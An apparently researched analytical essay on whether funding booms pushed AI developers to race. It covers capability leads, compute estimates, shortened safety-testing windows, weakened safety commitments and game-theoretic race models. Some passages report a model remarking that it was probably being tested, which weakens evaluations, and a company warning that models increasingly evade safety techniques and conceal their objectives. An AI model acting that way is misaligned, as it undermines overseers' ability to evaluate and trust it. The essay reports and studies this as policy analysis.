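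Measured by developer instead of by model, leads after GPT-4 typically lasted about eleven weeks, and the longest lasted 216 days. OpenAI had the best public model for about four-fifths of the time between March 2023 and the end of August 2026, and Anthropic or Google had it for the rest.

So the frontier became more crowded after 2023, but only a few developers competed there. We also cannot tell from short leads whether any developer hurried. OpenAI may have replaced its own models so often because Google and Anthropic were close behind, or because customers wanted each improvement as soon as it was ready.

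### Estimates of training compute

The other common measure is the amount of computation used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Companies rarely publish the number, so Epoch estimates it from what is known about the chips, the training time and the model's size.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
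|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

Epoch marks the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used seven or eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored lower. DeepSeek matched GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute.

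Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that compute in the very largest training runs had grown fivefold a year, which would be a factor of more than 50 over two and a half years. Yet most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest runs no longer reliably produced the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming rivals' best models.

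OpenAI's numbering used to be a rough guide to scale because each whole-number GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifteenth of that, and thinks it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier.

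A change in training methods explains this. Developers first pre-train a model to predict a vast amount of text. They then post-train it, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Post-training then became much more productive with new techniques for making "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimated that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

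OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose not to because experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, suitable training data was scarce, and it was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, which led in coding. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

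This is Epoch's inference about OpenAI's reasons, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is correct, pressure from rivals made a final training run smaller. Anyone who took larger runs as the sign of racing would have concluded that OpenAI eased off in 2025, when it was probably hurrying.

Epoch expected the next GPT generation to return to larger training runs, because post-training would make up most of the total compute if developers kept multiplying it for much more than a year. Outsiders had little data to check this. Epoch's July 2026 table gives estimates for several openly downloadable models released that year, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but none for closed models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure is therefore missing for the companies and the year in which funding rose most.

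### Where the rest of the compute goes

Even a perfect estimate of the final training run would leave out most of what a developer spends on compute for research and development. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending in order to list their shares.

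Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars by dividing the operations by the chips' actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed and price. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed and cost $2.25 an hour, the run cost about $11 million. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu used for pre-training, the cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $25 million. MiniMax's higher share also depends largely on one video model whose compute they had to guess. Without that model, the share is about 12 per cent.

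These doubts don't reverse the finding, since even the highest of the three estimates leaves more than three-quarters of research compute outside the final runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch. Over the same period, the final run for its flagship model probably shrank.

Serving customers uses much of the rest. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spent about 27 per cent of its compute budget serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66 per cent on training, research and its own use of Claude. If its final training runs took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, they cost roughly $600 million in that half-year, out of nearly $9 billion spent on compute. The share may well differ between the companies.

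Total research compute is therefore a better gauge of effort than the final training run, but outsiders usually learn it late. Epoch AI used press reports from December 2025 to put Anthropic's total expenses for that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, and expected these figures to be nearly final. Anthropic's prospectus later gave operating costs of $12.65 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same items, but a gap that large would exceed most year-to-year changes a researcher might attribute to money.

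### Whether the frontier moved faster

The rate at which the best ECI score rises does not depend on how developers divide their progress into releases. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent, starting in October 2024, in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

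Money could explain faster progress at the frontier, since Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI dates from January 2023 and fifteen months is a plausible delay between raising money and seeing better models. But the arrival of reasoning models explains more of the detail. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, and in April 2026 Epoch AI reported that three of four capability measures had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models. In Epoch's September 2026 analysis, record-setting reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning ones by 6. If more money had simply sped up everything, non-reasoning models should have accelerated too.

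One weakness of that argument is that the older kind of model may have improved slowly because it received less of the new money, since developers moved their people and chips to reasoning once they saw it worked. Reasoning was also expensive to develop. Still, the technique clearly mattered a great deal at any given level of spending. DeepSeek, which had fewer chips, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that scored 140, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5, released a month later, scored 138.

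Between September 2024 and September 2026, the frontier rose at a nearly constant rate. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, and Astra scored 166. Funding grew enormously over those two years, but the frontier did not rise any faster. However, if each extra point takes more compute than the last, the growth in funding may be what kept progress steady, and a funding drought would slow it. Globaia's later figure of 174 is above the trend but within the range Epoch expected for early December.

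The essay *General capability* raises the more basic objection that the size of a point on the ECI depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The choice of benchmarks also depends partly on which models exist. An apparent acceleration might therefore come partly from how Epoch built the scale. The same objection applies to the straight line after 2024, so it weakens the case that money sped up the frontier as well as the case that it did not.

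### How soon each measure could respond to money

Spending on research compute can respond to new capital within months. Developers mostly rent their chips, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A richer developer can therefore outbid other users for existing capacity, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent from SpaceX. Smaller updates made by further post-training can follow soon after, so the number of releases may also rise fairly quickly.

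The largest training runs take a year or more to respond, because they need new data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the planned capacity of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project for OpenAI, at more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026, fifteen months after the project was announced. Training then adds months, and the best ECI score can rise only after the developer releases the result. Chip supply is also a limit. Epoch found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling about every nine months. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

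Some measures hardly respond to abundant capital. The length of a training run has a practical ceiling, which Epoch AI puts at about nine months, so money can buy more chips for a run but little extra time. Version numbers are a marketing choice. How long a developer stays ahead depends on its resources relative to its rivals', so the order need not change when investors fund all of them generously.

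Most of Anthropic's cash arrived between February and June 2026. By December, that money could have affected its research spending and the number of its smaller releases, but any effect on its largest training runs would probably not be visible before 2027.

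## How to tell whether safety testing was cut short

Release dates show how fast a developer moves, but not how carefully it tests its models. A developer with more chips could release models more often and still test each one for as long as before. To find out whether it did, an outsider needs to know when testing started and ended and what the testers did. Developers rarely publish all of this.

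### What a testing window contains

During the testing window, evaluators run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Other testers do red-teaming, attacking the model to get past its safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour. Developers also give early access to some outside evaluators, including METR, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception. The developer then publishes results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, usually on the day of release.

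Capability tests take time because evaluators have to find the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a task with a poor set-up may succeed with a better one, so a rushed test tends to make a model look safer than it is. One person who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous capabilities did not emerge until two months into testing.

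Some tests are automated and take only hours, so a shorter testing period may mean that the developer tested less or that it tested more efficiently.

### How to date a window from public documents

The release date is usually easy to find, but the start of the testing window is harder to establish. Some system cards give the date when training finished. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and it released the model on 14 March 2023, so testers had at most about seven months with the trained model. Outside evaluators sometimes state in their reports when they got access and to which version. If they first got an earlier version than the one customers received, they had less time to test the released model than the time between their first access and the release.

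The system card's publication date is a poor indicator of whether testing was cut short. A developer can finish its tests before release and publish the results weeks later, or publish a long card on launch day that describes hurried tests.

Release is also becoming a less useful end point, because developers use new models internally first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, promises a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one with each release. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them. Employees could therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn anything about its risks.

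### The cases with reported dates

The best-documented case of a short testing period is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week was enough time to complete them but not the best way to do it, and a company spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests took nine days and that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the release.

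If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI shortened this window to upstage a Google event. That is ordinary commercial rivalry, which can occur without a recent windfall or a belief that the winner takes everything. OpenAI's main funding deals came sixteen months before the launch and five months after it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted this with six months for GPT-4 and quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said testing time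 had been cut from months to days. These articles all relay the same Financial Times investigation, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

The comparison between six months and a few days is also imperfect. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, whereas many 2025 models were upgrades to models OpenAI had already tested. The six months covered the work on GPT-4 as a whole, while the "days" were the time some testers had. But METR, which isn't known to have been one of the newspaper's sources, wrote a few days later that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time". That supports the claim that outside evaluators were hurried, but not that OpenAI's own tests took only days.

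Testing time did not simply keep shrinking after that. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that it had already tested the model and that it publishes cards at general release. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the launch. Outsiders could not check either claim at launch. Neither case shows how long the tests took, so both are evidence of late disclosure and only possibly of less testing.

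Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that more days of testing might not have been enough. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Apollo judged that it would need new experiments, which would take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment.

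| Model | Released | Time reported | Who gave the figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about six months | press; consistent with OpenAI's dates | how much of it went to dangerous-capability tests |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | seven to nine days for catastrophic-risk tests | employees and other insiders, through the press | a schedule from OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | none | nobody | start and length of testing |
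| o3 | April 2025 | days for some testers; "relatively short" for METR | insiders, through the press; METR | length of OpenAI's own tests |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | none | nobody | start and length of testing |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about four weeks for METR | METR | length of OpenAI's own tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | twelve days for Apollo | Anthropic | length of Anthropic's own tests |

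The table omits the UK AI Security Institute because there is no figure to list for it. The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. They described their testing time as limited and warned that more time could have changed their conclusions.

The table's entries measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a trend. Six months is the whole testing period for one model, while four weeks is the time one outside group had access to another. The table also has no testing window for any model released after Anthropic's cash jumped in the first half of 2026, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out just before the February round. The reported windows therefore cannot show whether the best-documented increase in funding shortened testing.

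Some machine-written wikis claim that testing time fell by 40 to 60 per cent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That claim should be rejected unless someone produces a primary source for it. Calculating such an average would require the start and end dates of testing for many models at several developers, which the developers have not published. The figure also doesn't match the reported cases. A drop from six months to one week is about 96 per cent, and a drop from six months to the four weeks METR had with GPT-5 is about 85 per cent, although neither pair of figures is directly comparable.

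### How written commitments came to depend on rivals

Companies also publish rules for when they will test, add safeguards or stop. These documents have exact dates and wording, so changes to them are easier to establish than how long testing took. However, a company can weaken its rules without changing what it does, or follow them and still test badly.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

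Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Its weak point is the condition about overall risk. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little danger, so the condition becomes easier to meet as other developers become less careful. If every developer applied the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

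Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quoted it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes the original promise as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The promise was slightly conditional even before 2026, because the October 2024 version of the policy let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted its own clause about six months after that version.

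Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
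- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also when people worried about racing would most want one. The situation is likely to arise, because developers' leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index after GPT-4 typically lasted about eleven weeks. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

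Version 3.0 adds some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. Outsiders could therefore criticize some of the reasoning that OpenAI's clause leaves to the company.

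### Whether the companies named money, rivals or neither

Each company explained its changes, and the explanations can be sorted by the cause given. The table also includes two less publicized changes by Anthropic, both listed in the policy's revision history.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | Money, rivals or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allowed six months' worth of upgrades between full assessments, up from three | frequent evaluations crowded out more thorough ones | neither |
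| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements | a rival might release a risky system without safeguards | rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders | the threats at that level did not warrant it | neither |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause | a pause by one company could leave the least careful ones setting the pace | rivals |

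The May 2025 change deserves some suspicion because it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mostly from outsiders misusing the model, not from employees stealing it. That may be right, but the company was judging a requirement it would soon have to meet.

Anthropic was much more explicit in February 2026, when it blamed a "collective action problem" in its policy, meaning that each developer's restraint achieves little unless the others show restraint too. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that the company denied giving in to market pressure. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also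 conceded in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a rival's behaviour.

Neither company blamed money, but that is weak evidence that money played no part, since a company has little reason to tell the public that its investors make it less careful. Blaming rivals is more respectable, and those rivals may be strong because investors funded them.

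Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion, and it had ended 2025 with enough cash and short-term investments to cover more than a year and a half of operating costs. This counts against the simple form of claim (c), that plentiful money lets developers slow down. Anthropic's own terms suggest that a lead over competitors matters more than money, because its first promise to delay depends on having such a lead. Its later conduct was not uniformly less careful, though, since it and OpenAI both held back some work on safety grounds in 2026.

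### Evidence that testing improved

Several changes suggest that testing was not cut short. System cards became much longer: GPT-4's was 60 pages in 2023, while Claude Opus 4.6's was more than 200. Page counts measure disclosure more than testing effort, and a long card can describe short tests. Still, outsiders learned from Anthropic's own disclosure that Apollo had declined to assess Opus 4.6.

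Developers also used more outside testers. OpenAI reported that more than 50 experts examined GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners that included the British and American government institutes. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish disagreements. But the reviewer gets the report at about the same time as the board and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic could therefore approve and release the model before the review is finished, though it wrote that it would try to have reviews completed first.

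Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Such evaluators could make the testing window matter less, because they would see models before the near-final version exists.

Automation might have shortened some testing windows without making the tests less careful. OpenAI argued in April 2025 that it could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It had built automated evaluations and kept slower "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated ones measured the right things. The Decoder mentioned this new procedure alongside the reports of shortened reviews. Automated tests are weakest at detecting dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Outsiders could test OpenAI's explanation if the company published how many expert reviews it ran for each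 model and how long they took.

Developers released some of the strongest models of 2026 in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A staged release continues testing with real users and limits the damage if earlier tests missed something. It also brings in customers and publicity early, so caution may not be the only reason for it.

In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its testing rule to allow six months between full assessments. This might improve testing by giving evaluators time to develop better methods instead of repeating the old ones. Critics who count assessments would still record the change as a cut, though those who care about the quality of each one might welcome it.

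### What Anthropic told investors about evaluation time

Anthropic acknowledged in the risk section of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to a CBS News paraphrase. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic also wrote that it might discover some capabilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense.

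Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence that the problems they describe had already happened. Companies list possible problems partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding the risks, and Anthropic's list ran to more than 90 pages.

In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic went further and wrote that it had in the past failed to promptly notice a large increase in the speed of its own research, and that this might happen again. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company also wrote that its growing use of AI in research could raise capabilities faster than it could develop and check safeguards. Based on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, it said it might also soon reach its policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. It said that no existing model had crossed this threshold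 and that it was considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of development.

In version 3.0, that threshold is the same doubling of progress that makes a model "highly capable". If Anthropic reached it and kept its testing windows at their present length, evaluators would have half as much time for each step in capability. Its promises to delay would also apply for the first time, if the conditions about competitors were met.

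Anthropic attributes the danger mainly to AI speeding up research, and Mills adds that pressure from stock-market investors could worsen the conflict with safety. But shareholders have limited power to force the company to hurry. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh their interests against its stated public purpose, and its founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The pressure would have to work indirectly, for example through the share price or the need to pay for computing contracts.

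More money could buy more evaluators and chips for testing, but it would not solve some of the problems Anthropic describes. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported the company's warning that models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Apollo had a related difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, when it lacked the time to invent a better test.

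## What race models predict when money is added

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of the race between AI developers. The players in each model choose how fast or how carefully to work, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. None of the models below includes investors, loans or companies that run out of cash. Money would still affect the results by changing things the models do include, such as the number of developers, the compute each one has, the value of winning and what a developer loses by waiting another month. A funding boom may change all of these together, and their effects on the race do not all go in the same direction.

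### More teams, and teams that can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Teams also have a level of "enmity" towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

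If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If every team can see all the capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay ahead.

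Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 4.7 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

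In Armstrong and colleagues' model, funding new teams would usually raise the danger, while funding existing teams could raise or lower it. When capabilities are public, the winner's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Funding that helped the runner-up close half the gap would therefore halve the leader's safety, while the same money given to the leader would widen the gap and make the leader more careful. However, the model assigns capability at random, so teams cannot buy it, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

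Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, takes nearly the opposite view of how the number of competitors matters. In his model, players who restrict their technology more loosely are stronger in the contest, but the chance of a catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses, and a catastrophe harms everyone. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore gives up strength without gaining any safety. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are. Polborn finds that two players are the worst case, because with more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins.

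In his condition for equilibrium, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)p ÷ N(N + p), where N is the number of players and p is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. For p = 0.1, this expression equals 0.024 with two players and 0.022 with three. For p = 10, it equals 0.42 with two and 0.51 with three. Two rivals are worst only if p is below 1, meaning that the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. That is plausible for a person who fears human extinction, but less so for a company that counts only the loss of its own business, because a company that expects to lose the race may have little business left to protect.

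According to Polborn, who gets the money matters more than how many developers get it. If investors fund one newcomer who wants the prize much more than the incumbents do, that newcomer could lead every developer to lower its standards, even though adding a player would by itself calm the race.

### A bigger pool of money or a more divided one

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The number of firms and the resources of each firm have separate effects, and the word "funding" tends to obscure the difference.

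If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of disaster rises. If instead each firm gets more resources, the risk rises or falls depending on whether the number of firms is above a critical number. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI, even allowing for the chance of disaster. Extra resources then appear to reduce risk, presumably because the firm will spend part of the new money protecting its expected gain. Above the critical number, a firm expects AGI to make it worse off but races anyway because the others are racing. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

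A funding boom enlarges the pool and may also divide it among more firms. In this model, whether the money raised since 2023 increased risk depends on whether the number of serious contenders was above the critical number. The critical number depends on things outsiders cannot observe, such as how likely each company thinks a disaster is.

### When two firms pause

Armstrong's teams choose once, but real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms continuously choose how fast to increase their capability, from zero up to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises steadily at less than that maximum speed. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits,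 and the risk grows as that firm moves further above it. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

When the danger is low, the only equilibrium found is for both firms to race. When it is high, both pace. In between, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. In the pacing equilibrium, a leading firm races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits, while the firm behind races to catch up. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until the threshold reaches them.

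Development has no direct cost in this model, so cheaper money cannot speed up a firm by making progress more affordable. Money would affect the race mainly through the discount rate, which is how much less a firm values next year's profit than this year's. A company with patient investors has a low discount rate, while one about to run out of cash behaves as if it has a very high one. A lower discount rate favours pacing, which supports claim (c), that plentiful money lets developers slow down.

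Two other effects could offset this:

- **Speed relative to safety.** If money raised the firms' maximum speed but not the speed of safety research, the threshold would rise more slowly in comparison, and that on its own favours racing.
- **Secrecy.** Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities hidden for longer, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company with years of cash can afford to keep a strong model to itself. That may look like caution from outside, but it could make rivals less willing to pause.

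An experiment supports the idea that firms race harder when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were lagging, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. If companies behave similarly, money that lets one developer pull away could make the others less careful. But companies, unlike participants in a stylised game, have safety teams, regulators and customers.

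Waiting can also be profitable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. A well-funded company can more easily sustain such a delay.

### Gan's race, step by step

Gan models the race numerically, with three labs that start when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He calls the time between these points the takeoff period.

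Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making models more capable for the whole period. At full speed, 50 per cent goes to that research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Research has diminishing returns, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. But better models speed up the research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

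Danger comes from having a very capable model and from training an even stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers, so a lab that moves more slowly has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so a lab that hurries also puts the other two at risk but counts only its own loss.

**The contest for the prize.** If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much as that business. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 8 per cent, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

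A lab will accept another month of delay if it removes enough danger. How much is enough is given by a formula:

N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), k is how much a month's head start matters (7.5 per cent), and p is the prize's share of everything the labs could win or keep (50 per cent). The result is about 8.3 per cent, so a racing lab waits another month only if waiting reduces accumulated hazard by at least 0.083. (An accumulated hazard of 0.12 is about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.) Under a common rule, the labs move together, so none gains or loses a lead, and the required reduction is only 0.0025.

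The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the importance of a head start so that racing labs would behave this way. The model adds the 69 months and an explanation of the difference. The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 per cent of compute. If the rule may delay the finish by at most a year, the labs take 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

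If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing about 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the danger its own research creates, ending the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders of calculation is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Under Gan's assumptions, the contest therefore explains much of the gap, but its share depends on how dangerous AI is and on the order of the calculation.

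The next table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time. The times for the smaller and larger prizes come from applying his equations to the research shares he reports.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
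| Prize equal to the business each lab keeps | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Prize nine times the business each lab keeps | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The result for extra labs depends partly on an assumption that each added lab reduces every other lab's contribution to the danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs and weakens as more join, which is closer to Polborn's result. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

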